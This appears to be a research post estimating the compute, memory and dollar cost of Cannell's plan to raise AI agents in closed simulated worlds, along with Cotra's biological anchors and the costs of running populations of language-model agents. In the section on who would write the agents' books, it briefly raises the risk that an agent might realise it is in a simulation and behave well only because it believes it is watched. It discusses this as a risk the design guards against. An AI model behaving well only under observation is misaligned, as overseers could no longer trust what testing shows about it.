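*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, by Cannell, starts from 1e14 synapses and settles on 1e16 operations per second, though the total depends on what one counts. Doing one operation for each signal, at about one signal per second per synapse, would take 1e14 operations per second. But GPUs are bad at skipping silent connections, and a GPU that updated every connection 100 times per second, the top firing rate, would do 1e16. It would do 1e17 if it also had to calculate the connections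 that don't exist, since only about one in ten possible local connections exists.

Cotra's estimate for the artificial agent is the same. She expects engineers' first designs to need about ten times as much computation as a brain, which raises the estimate from 1e15 to 1e16.

### One lifetime of computation

Cotra's lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes from birth to peak productivity, which she takes to be a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

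*1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP*

She expects an artificial learner to be much less efficient, so she then multiplies this by about 1,000, a figure she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her main evidence is that artificial learners need more experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which she counts as about 100 lifetimes of reading. A larger network also needs both more compute per second of experience and more seconds of experience, so a network ten times the size needs about a hundred times the training compute.

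Her other two reasons are less precise. She briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make, and she thinks training is similar to manufacturing. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and solid objects. Engineers would have to build this in, or the agent would have to learn it.

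The result is a median of 1e27 FLOP for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She then lowers the probability that the amounts of compute companies could already afford in 2020 would be enough, because if they were, somebody would probably have succeeded by then. This raises the median to 1e28. She gives the lifetime anchor little weight in her forecast, 5 per cent according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report.

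Byrnes thinks the multiplier should be well below 1. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers will one day work out the brain's learning method and that it differs fundamentally from today's neural networks. The amount of text GPT-3 needed would then be of little use in predicting how much experience that method needs, which should be about as much as a person needs.

He also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. At the chip efficiency he used, 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts. The conversion into FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage, and another factor of 1,000 would mean 200 megawatts for one simulated brain. (Chips have improved so much that an H100 reaches 1e15 FLOP/s at peak on about 700 watts.)

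He goes below 1 because engineers can copy what a circuit does without copying the circuit. For example, some groups of neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating 30 such neurons takes far more computation than calculating a sine wave with one line of code.

The double-counting argument answers only part of Cotra's case. Converting a brain's activity into FLOP doesn't settle how many seconds of experience the artificial learner needs, which is the subject of her GPT-3 comparison. Byrnes avoids this question by assuming a learner that learns as quickly as a person. On that assumption, the lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to train such a learner once someone has invented it, but leaves out the work of inventing it. He guesses that turning a first rough version into an industrial tool would take another three to six years, based on how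 fast deep learning developed after 2012.

### Checking the ten-million-dollar childhood

Cannell's estimate uses the larger brain figure and no multiplier:

*1e16 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e25 FLOP*

In the comments on his proposal, he estimated that this would take about 300 GPU-years and cost under $10 million, which he called "nearly nothing". The arithmetic is right. A GPU that does 1e15 FLOP/s would need 1e10 seconds, which is 317 years or 2.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $5.6 million. A thousand such GPUs would finish in 116 days.

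This assumes that learning takes no compute beyond what acting takes and that the chips always run at peak speed. Neither holds for the usual methods. If the agent learned from each step once by the standard gradient method, the learning factor would be about 4. Large training programs reach only part of the chips' peak speed, and the table assumes 40 per cent.

| Assumptions | FLOP | GPU-years | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
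|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's figure | 1e25 | 317 | $5.6 million | 116 days |
| with a learning factor of 4 | 4e25 | 1,270 | $22 million | 1.3 years |
| also at 40 per cent of peak speed | 4e25 | 3,170 | $56 million | 3.2 years |

Evidence from existing agents suggests a learning factor well above 1, though a brain-like method might have one close to 1 because a brain learns while it runs. BBF, the sample-efficient Atari agent, has a learning factor of at least 770. An agent with the same factor would need 8e27 FLOP for its childhood, which would cost $4.3 billion at peak speed. Cotra's multiplier of 1,000 would give a similar figure, though the match is partly luck.

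Memory is a further problem. Cannell's 10 terabytes for the network's connections allows only about one bit per connection. Gradient training normally stores around 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps running averages of past gradients as well as precise copies of the parameters. For 1e14 connections, that is 1.6 petabytes, the full memory of 20,000 80-gigabyte GPUs. The total cost needn't rise if all those GPUs stay busy, but a thousand would no longer be enough to run the project.

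The GPUs stay busy only if many copies of the agent learn at once. A thousand GPUs at peak speed can run 100 brain-sized agents in real time, so the 116-day figure assumes that 100 copies divide 32 years of experience between them. If the learning needed one continuous life, a single copy would occupy the same cluster for 32 years, using about 1 per cent of its computing capacity, at a cost of around $560 million.

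The estimate of the brain's compute matters as much as any of these corrections. Replacing 1e16 with the ends of the range, 1e14 and 1e17, changes the $56 million in the last row to $560,000 or $560 million. A large technology company could afford even the high end, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle if one childhood of experience is enough.

### What if one lifetime isn't enough?

Cotra put most of her weight on estimates that drop this assumption. They start from how today's neural networks learn and use the formula

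*compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of horizons*

The effective horizon is how much subjective time must pass before one can tell whether a change to the agent helped. The number of horizons is how many of these periods training requires, and it grows with the agent's number of parameters.

She estimates the number of parameters from the computation the agent uses to run. Common network designs use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each forward pass. She assumes 0.1 to 10 passes per second, so an agent running at 1e16 FLOP/s would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centres her estimate on 3e14, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

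Her rule for the number of horizons comes from experiments with much smaller networks. A simpler rule of one horizon per parameter gives totals within about a factor of ten of hers:

| Range of horizons | Middle value | Subjective experience needed | FLOP by the simple rule | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 300 million years | 1e32 | 1e31 |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 300 billion years | 1e35 | 3e34 |
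| 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 300 trillion years | 1e38 | 1e38 |

Even the shortest horizon implies about ten million human lifetimes of experience. Cannell's 1e25 differs from these figures mainly because he assumes that the agent will learn as quickly as a person, while Cotra extrapolates from networks that need more data as they grow. Both calculations use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so the agent's size explains almost none of the difference.

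She calls the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her models, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same share of the rest goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If the share is 80 per cent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20 per cent, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody has measured this share for a human-level agent.

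Another of her estimates, the genome anchor, keeps the long horizon but assumes fewer parameters. Perhaps the agent has to learn only 750 megabytes of information, the size of the genome, in the slow way evolution did, and can learn everything else quickly. With an average horizon of five years, the simple rule gives 1e33 FLOP, and her median estimate is 3e33 FLOP.

Cotra was sceptical of this. She calculated that, if it were true, a network with a small fraction of a mouse brain's power could be trained to pick up new video games for about $2.25 million. In 2020, nobody had produced such an agent despite several attempts. DeepMind's AdA has since learned to master unfamiliar 3D tasks within minutes. This weakens her objection, although all of AdA's tasks came from one family of simulated worlds.

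### Rerunning evolution

The most expensive estimate supposes that engineers can't improve on natural selection at all. They would have to search for a human-level mind as evolution did, starting from the first animals with neurons. Cotra puts the time at roughly 1e16 seconds, or several hundred million years. She assumes that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that around 1e21 such animals were alive at any moment:

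*1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP*

People contribute little to this rate. Seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 1e25, and people did not exist for nearly all of that history.

One objection is that this estimate counts only the animals' neurons. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the soil, the weather, the food and the other animals. It would also mean simulating the parts of the body that solve hard problems without neurons, such as the immune system when it fights an infection.

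The compute needed to simulate the environment depends on the detail required. Suppose the simulation spends 4e24 FLOP/s on the environment, which raises the total by 40 per cent. The Earth has about 5e14 square metres of surface, so each ten-metre by ten-metre square gets nearly 1e12 FLOP/s, comparable to a graphics card, but each worm's surroundings get only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s of surroundings instead would raise the total about ten-million-fold, to 1e48 FLOP.

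Cotra also gives reasons why the estimate could be too high. Natural populations were probably far larger than the search required, and survival is a noisy test of an animal's abilities, so engineers could use fewer animals and cleaner tests. These corrections could move the total by many orders of magnitude either way, which makes the evolution anchor a poor guide to how much compute a real project would use. It also isn't a firm upper limit, because it assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence as fast as the first.

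### Who would write the books?

A child grows up among people who already know how to talk, cook and count. Cannell's agents couldn't learn from the internet, because he wants to watch how they treat one another while they believe their world is real. An agent that had read about computers might suspect it was in a simulation and behave well only because it thought it was being watched.

A commenter on Cannell's proposal objected that it withholds the data that lets current models learn quickly, which civilisation has already produced. Without that data, the simulation would have to recreate whatever produced it, and the effort would be closer to simulating a civilisation than a single person. The commenter also expected Cannell to need many runs, across many different worlds, before he had a safe agent.

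The table shows what this could cost at 1e16 FLOP/s per agent, with no allowance for learning.

| What the simulation has to contain | Years of life, all agents | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| one childhood | 32 | 1e25 |
| a village of 150 for 30 years | 4,500 | 1.4e27 |
| enough agents to type GPT-3's training text | 7,100 | 2e27 |
| the same village for 1,000 years | 150,000 | 5e28 |
| 100 billion lives, roughly all of human history | 3 trillion | 1e36 |

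The figure in the third row is far too low because it assumes non-stop typing at one word per second, with no time to learn or think about what to write.

Cannell equates GPT-3's training text with 5,000 years of human experience. He assumes 500 billion tokens and a reading speed of 300 tokens a minute. Someone reading day and night at that speed would cover 158 million tokens a year, which he rounds down to 100 million. Without the rounding, the text would take about 3,200 years to read, or 4,800 for a reader who slept eight hours a night. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,900 years without sleep or 2,900 with it.

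His figure for GPT-3's compute, 3e24 FLOP, is further off. The usual estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give about 3e23. GPT-3 therefore used about a thirtieth of the compute in his simulated childhood, rather than a third. The comparison also counts only reading time. He acknowledges this, likening GPT-3 to a small language region of a brain that is very old and experienced but impaired.

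Cannell gave the commenter three replies. The first was that simulating the world takes little compute compared with running the agents in it. His simplest version of a world is a text adventure in which a language model describes the surroundings, and the next is something like Minecraft. Cotra also expects the agent to use most of the compute, but she is less confident because in 2020 a game-playing agent and its game engine used comparable amounts. Cannell is probably right for a brain-sized agent, since even a detailed household simulator needs only about one GPU to run in real time, compared with ten for the agent's arithmetic.

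His second reply was that the agent's data is its own life, which the simulation generates as it runs, so there is no dataset to recreate. The agent's world would resemble an earlier period of history or a fantasy novel, with books, customs and a system of magic in place of technology. Human writers could supply these with help from language models, so long as they left out modern knowledge.

This answers the objection by dropping its premise. If people write the books, they bring an edited form of human culture into the simulation, and nobody has to simulate the centuries that produced it. The largest estimates in the table apply only to agents that must invent language, farming and mathematics.

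The agents would still need somebody to talk to. Cannell suggests that people might enter the simulation to guide the first ones. A carer who spent eight hours a day with an agent for its first five years would work 14,600 hours, which would cost about $440,000 at $30 an hour, though the simulation would have to run at human speed during those hours. Language models could play other characters. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and speaks five tokens per second needs about 1e13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the agent needs. A hundred of these characters, all talking at once, would add a tenth to the compute required.

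How well an agent could learn from such company is unknown, since role-playing models are easier to deal with than people.

### Can simulated agents build a culture of their own?

A few experiments have tested whether learning agents can pass knowledge from one generation to the next. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) put new agents in a world where they could watch an agent from the previous generation, and trained them to combine imitation with exploration. Knowledge built up in the agents' memory of recent events in one version, and through successive generations of training in another. In both versions, later generations outperformed agents that had the same total amount of experience in a single lifetime.

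That last result means that dividing a fixed amount of experience among generations of agents can work better than giving it all to one agent. DeepMind also trained its XLand agents in generations.

But these agents passed on solutions only to small puzzles, such as a sequence to remember or a route to follow. They had no language, and nobody can tell from such tasks how many generations agents would need to develop writing or algebra. Humans took thousands of generations, though most people weren't trying to develop either one.

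### One extra run, or hundreds?

In his third reply, Cannell said he expects researchers to develop human-level agents by testing designs in increasingly rich simulated worlds anyway. If that takes *N* full training runs, doing them all in closed worlds adds only one more, in which the finished design learns about the real world. On this view, the precaution adds 1e25 FLOP, whatever *N* is.

This works if an agent can show its potential without modern knowledge. Cannell argues that it can, since the human brain has hardly changed in several thousand years. But he also concedes that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and would more likely have become a farmer. An agent from such a world could learn as well as a human and still be useless for programming or medicine until the extra run. Researchers would also have to judge whether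 a design is promising from how well its agents do at tasks such as farming.

The argument includes only the cost of the precaution, not the cost of the whole project, which is *N* + 1 runs. A hundred full runs would take 1e27 FLOP, which would cost $560 million at peak speed, or $5.6 billion after the corrections for learning and utilisation. Cannell acknowledges that exploratory runs and researchers' salaries make up most of the cost of developing advanced AI.

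Byrnes expects far fewer full-length runs, perhaps one or two, along with many small experiments. He notes that OpenAI appears to have trained the full GPT-3 only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings. This approach may not work for an agent raised in a simulation. A language model's loss follows a smooth curve as the model grows, so small models help predict how large ones will perform. Testing a smaller agent, or one with a shorter childhood, may not reveal whether an adult agent will be kind or competent.

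### What current training runs show

The largest published estimates of the compute used to train a single model now exceed 1e26 FLOP. That is a hundred times Cotra's unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime and ten times Cannell's estimate for a childhood. Cotra's other figures assume the training methods of 2020, so a fair comparison with them must also account for better algorithms.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, describes a 2025 review by John Crox that used data from Epoch AI. Crox found that the compute in the largest runs had grown about 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, for combined growth of 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's forecast had implied combined growth of only 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by only about 30 per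 cent a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification.

A threefold improvement every year for six years multiplies to about 730, so a run of 1e26 FLOP today would be equivalent to around 7e28 FLOP in 2020. The last column of the table adjusts for this. The weights come from Epoch AI's summary.

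| Anchor | Cotra's weight | FLOP with 2020 methods | Multiple of a 1e26 run | Multiple after better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 5% | 1e28 | 100 | 0.14 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 1e31 | 100,000 | 140 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 30 million | 41,000 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 300 million | 410,000 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 1e38 | 1 trillion | 1.4 billion |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 1,000 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

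She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The adjustment is rough. At the 30 per cent a year she expected, six years would give a factor of 5 rather than 730, and today's runs would still fall well short of the adjusted lifetime anchor.

Current training runs are evidence against the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which an ordinary neural network becomes human-level once it has used as much computation as a growing brain. Developers passed that amount long ago, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* still treats human-level AI as yet to come. Byrnes's version depends on a learning method that nobody has found, so runs that use existing methods can't test it, however much compute they use.

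According to the retrospective, the shortest horizon-based anchor is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. The retrospective also describes a horizon of years as unlikely, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. That leaves a range from hours to months.

This reasoning confuses two quantities. METR's time horizon is the length of task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is how long one must wait for feedback during training. A model trained with a short effective horizon can have a long time horizon if what it learned from quick feedback carries over to longer tasks. This seems to be true of language models. Most of their training has consisted of predicting the next token, yet METR measured a time horizon of 16 hours or more for one of them. Their success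 on long tasks is therefore evidence that short-horizon training, which takes relatively little compute, achieves more than Cotra feared it would, rather than evidence against the short-horizon anchor.

According to the retrospective, her forecast dates barely change if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The growth rate mattered much more than the choice of anchor. When Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, the estimated arrival of human-level AI moved to 2030. The long-horizon and evolution anchors remain untested, and nobody is likely to test them directly.

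We can't infer much from this about raising an agent from nothing, because the models behind the record figures learned from human text. OpenAI Five, one of the largest training runs without human recordings, used about 7e22 FLOP to update its network. That is less than a hundredth of what Cannell thinks a childhood would take, and the agent learned only one game.

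## What does it cost to run a population of large models?

A thousand language-model agents writing nonstop for 20 years would cost between about $6 million and $300 million at 2024 to 2026 prices, not counting the cost of the text they read. A thousand brain-sized agents would cost about $3.5 billion over the same period if they all ran on one shared network, and about $100 billion if each had its own network. The last two figures differ because of how chips use memory.

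### One fetch, many agents

At each step, a chip fetches the network's weights (its parameters) from memory and does arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time this takes on one GPU when the agents have little text to remember:

*time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × agents ÷ operations per second)*

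The number of agents affects only the arithmetic, because one fetch can serve them all. Extra agents are almost free until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, which happens at

*agents = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)*

The number of agents at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights doesn't depend on the size of the network. With the 2022 figures that Cannell uses, 1e15 operations and 1e12 bytes per second, and one byte per weight, that number is 500. An H100 does about 1e15 operations per second on two-byte weights and reads 3.35e12 bytes per second, which gives about 300 agents. Nvidia's later B200 does about 2.25 times the arithmetic with 2.4 times the bandwidth, which gives about 280.

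Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads all of that once per token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, so a single agent gets about 210 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $2.66. If 300 agents shared the GPU, each would still get 210 tokens per second, and a million tokens would cost less than a cent.

Making one agent faster is much harder. Spreading the weights over more GPUs shortens the fetch, but the GPUs then have to exchange results about four times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes longer as more GPUs take part. Beyond a certain number, adding GPUs slows the agent down. Erdil estimated these limits for H100s and short contexts:

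| Model | H100s needed for top speed | Top speed for one agent, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (design as outsiders reported it) | 173 | 56 |

The theoretical maximum speed of a network falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters, so a network a hundred times larger has a limit about ten times lower. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second.

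Chips that keep the whole network in memory on the processor avoid most of the fetching. Cannell notes that in 2022 the largest such chip had only 40 gigabytes of this memory, enough to hold a network the size of an insect's or lizard's brain, which it could run extremely fast.

### What agents can't share

Each agent also needs a working memory of its own. A language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in its context and every layer, so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again at each step. This store is the KV cache. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of memory chips for language models, gives its size:

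*bytes per agent = 2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number*

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized Alibaba model with 48 layers, 4 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, this comes to 96 KiB per token. Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TripleKV* that an agent with 50,000 tokens of history needs 4.6 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). An H100 has about 32 GiB left after loading the model, enough for six such agents. Running the 300 agents needed to use all of the GPU's arithmetic capacity would take about 43 times as much cache memory.

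The problem gets worse with larger models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,016 GiB of cache for 128 agents with 32,000 tokens each, according to *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026). That is 19 times the memory an eight-GPU machine has left after loading the weights.

Caches use up bandwidth as well as space, because the chip has to read each agent's cache at every step and can't reuse it for other agents. *HiKV* (2026) found that with long contexts, the cache accounts for about 20 per cent of Llama 3 8B's memory traffic when it serves one agent and over 90 per cent when it serves 64. At 20 per cent of traffic, one cache is a quarter the size of the weights. A step for 64 agents therefore reads the weights once, plus 16 times as much data in caches, and takes 13.6 times as long as a step for one agent. Total output rises only 4.7-fold, and no number of agents could raise it more than fivefold, so the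 300-agent calculation holds only for agents with short contexts.

Agents that spend much of their time waiting for tools can share a GPU by taking turns. Jaiswal and colleagues ran up to 20 agents on one H100. The agents' caches came to 127 GiB, so the system moved idle ones to ordinary memory or a solid-state drive. The GPU worked on only four to nine requests at once, and with standard software up to half of the active agents were waiting for their caches to load. Their program predicts when a tool will finish and starts loading the agent's cache from the drive beforehand. This cut the share of requests that had to wait for the drive from 45–76 per cent to under 10 per cent.

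Better designs also shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per token in each layer, but this takes about four times as much arithmetic in the part of the network that reads the cache. *Lachesis* (2026), another paper on memory for agents, points out that compression shrinks the cache only by a constant factor while contexts keep growing, and that discarding old entries makes models less accurate on long tasks.

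### Checking the claim about 1,000 GPUs

Cannell claims that 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 brain-sized agents if the agents share "the great majority" of their memory. He estimates that one agent needs a 10-terabyte network, read 100 times per second, and 1e16 operations per second. As a check on his claim, the table shows how many such agents 1,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could run.

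| What sets the limit | With his 2022 figures | With H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one shared network | 100 | 100 |
| Memory bandwidth, a separate network for each agent | 1 | 3 |
| Memory space, a separate network for each agent | 8 | 8 |

So the claim holds at the lower end, because sharing raises the number of agents from 1 to 100. The upper figure of 1,000 requires agents that run on 1e15 operations per second. That is Cotra's central estimate for a human brain, but only a tenth of the estimate Cannell uses.

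Cannell also allows each agent 10 to 100 gigabytes of working memory. The cluster could hold the working memories of a hundred agents at 100 gigabytes each, but reading them at every step would take as much bandwidth as reading the shared weights and would halve every agent's speed on the 2022 chips. A thousand agents would need 100 terabytes, more than the cluster has.

By the same figures, "the great majority" means that agents running on H100s would have to share about 98 or 99 per cent of the network. A hundred agents would have enough bandwidth left for each to keep between 135 and 225 gigabytes of private weights, or 1 to 2 per cent of the network, depending on the size of its working memory. On the 2022 chips, the shared weights alone use all the bandwidth, so any private weights would slow the agents down.

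All of this assumes the hardware reads every connection 100 times per second. A chip that could skip silent connections would allow much greater differences between the models.

The cost of a population also depends on whether its agents share a network. A brain-sized agent on a shared network needs the arithmetic of ten H100s, which costs $175,000 a year, while one with its own network needs the bandwidth of about 300 H100s, which costs $5.2 million a year. These figures assume perfect use of the chips and cover only acting. If the agents also learned, a shared network would have to learn from all of them at once, and anything only one agent should remember would have to fit in that agent's private part.

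### Between a clone and an individual

One way to make agents differ is to add a small set of private weights for each agent to every layer, which takes far less memory than giving each one a whole network. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, the add-on can be two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the large table's 67 million. The chip applies the large table for every agent and adds each agent's own correction. For a model with 70 billion parameters, such an add-on takes up about half a gigabyte, far less than the cache of an agent with a long history. It is enough to teach a style or a narrow skill, but it probably couldn't hold the differences between two agents with different upbringings.

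Most current projects use identical networks and give each agent its own written memory. The network reads the relevant notes at each step, so two copies with different histories act differently. The notes take little storage, but maintaining them takes work. *Agent Memory* (2026) compared several memory systems on a history that grew from 64,000 to a million tokens. Lookup time hardly changed, while disk use differed up to ninefold between systems. In systems where a model merges and rewrites old notes, the work of adding new ones grew faster than the history.

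Separate contexts also require less computation. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) compares five agents, each reading 4,000 tokens, to a single context of 20,000 tokens. The single context requires five times as many comparisons between tokens, because each token has to be compared with the others in its context.

Minor characters may not need a large model. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced each language-model agent with a tiny model fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand of the larger model's answers. Fitting cost a few dollars, and a society of any size could then run on a laptop. In tests on copies of eight published simulations, the method mostly predicted correctly where the errors would grow. But it is meant for questions about the whole society, such as how prices move, and doesn't show what any one agent thinks.

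The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for something in between: smaller models trained to imitate the most advanced ones closely enough for safety research. Such models would suit a simulation where the crowd has to hold conversations.

The more that agents share, the less diverse they are. Cannell expects engineers to compress whatever agents have in common, and warns that too much compression would produce a "hivemind" that explores only a narrow range of possible minds. He proposes putting copies of the same agent in different worlds, for example a hundred copies in a hundred worlds. Each world then looks varied to its inhabitants, except that they learn nearly a hundred times faster than they should, because each one also benefits from what its copies learn elsewhere. But a hundred worlds with a few agents each can't show how a large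 society behaves.

Copies in the same world influence one another too. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports that clones of one model stop being statistically independent once they interact. A society of a hundred clones therefore gives fewer than a hundred independent observations, and a researcher who wants more has to rerun the whole society. Reruns can take little compute, since the study's 56 main runs took about 90 GPU-hours.

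### Simulated societies so far

Generative Agents, a 2023 project, put 25 language-model characters in a small virtual town, and later simulated societies followed its design. Each character kept a written memory, reflected on it and made plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns students that even a version with three characters takes a lot of computation. It also describes AgentSociety, which simulates work, travel and spending in a city of more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a simulated social network with up to a million agents. OASIS reaches that size partly because many agents are inactive at any time and many actions happen without calling the language model.

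Other projects have published how long their simulations took or how much text they used:

- In *Project Sid* (2024), 50 agents in Minecraft built up friendships and dislikes over 12 game days.
- *AgentEconomist* (2026) runs experiments on a simulated economy of households.
- *Agentopia* (2026) follows 100 agents through ten years of work and relationships, then uses the lives that went well to train the model.
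- Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran a version with five agents in one apartment, using a model with 8 billion parameters.
- StudioMeyer, a small software studio, runs a town in which nine language-model citizens live among 25,000 simple background residents.

| Society | Language-model agents | Simulated time | Wall-clock time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | 50 | 12 game days | over 4 hours | – |
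| AgentEconomist | 5 households | 5 rounds | 20 minutes | 500,000 tokens |
| Agentopia | 100 | 10 years | – | 13.7 billion tokens |
| Luo's version | 5 | 1 year | 33 to 40 hours | one 12 GB consumer GPU |
| StudioMeyer's town | 9 | 60 years | 60 days | – |

Luo's agents lived through a year more than 200 times faster than real time, and StudioMeyer's citizens live 365 times faster. We can infer little about the model from either speed. A day in Minecraft lasts 20 minutes, so Project Sid's 12 days were four hours of ordinary play. StudioMeyer's citizens make four free decisions per simulated month, and a program fills in the rest.

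*Agentopia* is the largest of these runs by simulated time, with a thousand agent-years. It made 567,000 calls to the model, averaging about 24,000 tokens each. That is 567 calls per agent per simulated year, or about 11 a week, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 agent made 567 decisions in 76 seconds.

This makes a simulated year cheap. Agentopia's main model uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so 13.7 billion tokens take about 5e20 FLOP. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, that is 324 GPU-hours, or $650 for the whole society. The true cost was probably higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than reading it, but even at ten times the price, a year would cost $6.50 per agent.

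Long simulations have problems that short ones don't. In Luo's three runs, about 10 per cent of the activity records had a missing answer, and one run stopped after 50 weeks because the text for the next week didn't fit in the model's context. Between 14 and 18 per cent of the agents' descriptions of their solo activities were exact repeats of earlier ones. A larger model might repeat itself less, but it would take longer. Luo's setup handled one request at a time, so each extra agent would probably have added to the running time.

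*AgentEconomist* reports that running time and token use grow roughly in proportion to the number of households. At the rate it reports, simulating 10,000 households for five rounds would use a billion tokens and take 28 days on the same hardware.

### The bill for a thousand agents

An agent could make many more than 11 calls a week. If it wrote 10 tokens per second without pause, it would produce about 315 million tokens a year, which would cost $3,150 at $10 per million tokens. A thousand such agents would cost $63 million over 20 years.

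The price per token affects the cost most. For Anthropic's models, the table uses July 2026 prices from Lilly Tech Systems' *Agent Workload Cost Simulator*. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it uses the price after a cut that month, as reported by the software company Akka. For Llama 3 70B, it uses a 2024 price from Erdil.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One agent for a year | 1,000 agents for 20 years |
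|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | $0.90 | $284 | $5.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $378 | $7.6 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $1,575 | $32 million |
| the example above | $10 | $3,150 | $63 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $7,875 | $158 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $15,750 | $315 million |

Input makes up the larger part of most agents' bills, because an agent sends its whole history to the model again at every step. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), 99 per cent of the tokens over 693 runs were input. The system had already processed and cached 94.9 per cent of that input, so it had to compute only 6 per cent of all tokens.

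Suppose the agents in the example have the same mix of tokens. On Anthropic's price list, an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, and cached input costs about 90 per cent less than new input. Every million tokens of output then costs $10, plus $10 for new input and $19 for cached input. Including input therefore multiplies the bill by 3.9, to about $245 million. Without caching, the bill would be $1.3 billion.

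An itemised bill in Konrad's *Cost Rollup* supports this estimate. It totals $3,879 for a project with one coordinating agent and 58 workers. Output accounted for 20.5 per cent of that, and nearly all the rest was for storing and rereading cached text. The total was therefore 4.9 times the cost of output. At that ratio, the thousand agents would cost about $310 million.

Few agents work without pause. A small company that runs eight agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent $1,154.52 on them in their first week, according to *What our AI agents actually cost (with receipts)*. That is about $7,500 per agent per year, around 40 per cent of what an agent writing 10 tokens per second all year would cost at that model's prices with the same mix of input. Bills also vary a lot between tasks, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that even two runs of the same coding task could differ 30-fold in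 the tokens they used.

The cost depends on the number of tokens, not on how fast the agents live, until faster service costs more per token. If 10 tokens count as one subjective second and the model generates 100 tokens per second, the 20 simulated years take two real years. These figures exclude training. If the agents also learn from what they do, at a learning factor of 4, the computation alone would cost about four times as much.

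### From a training run to a population

A company that has just trained a large model owns or rents enough chips to run a huge number of copies of it. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token for training and two for running, the number of parameters cancels out:

*copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)*

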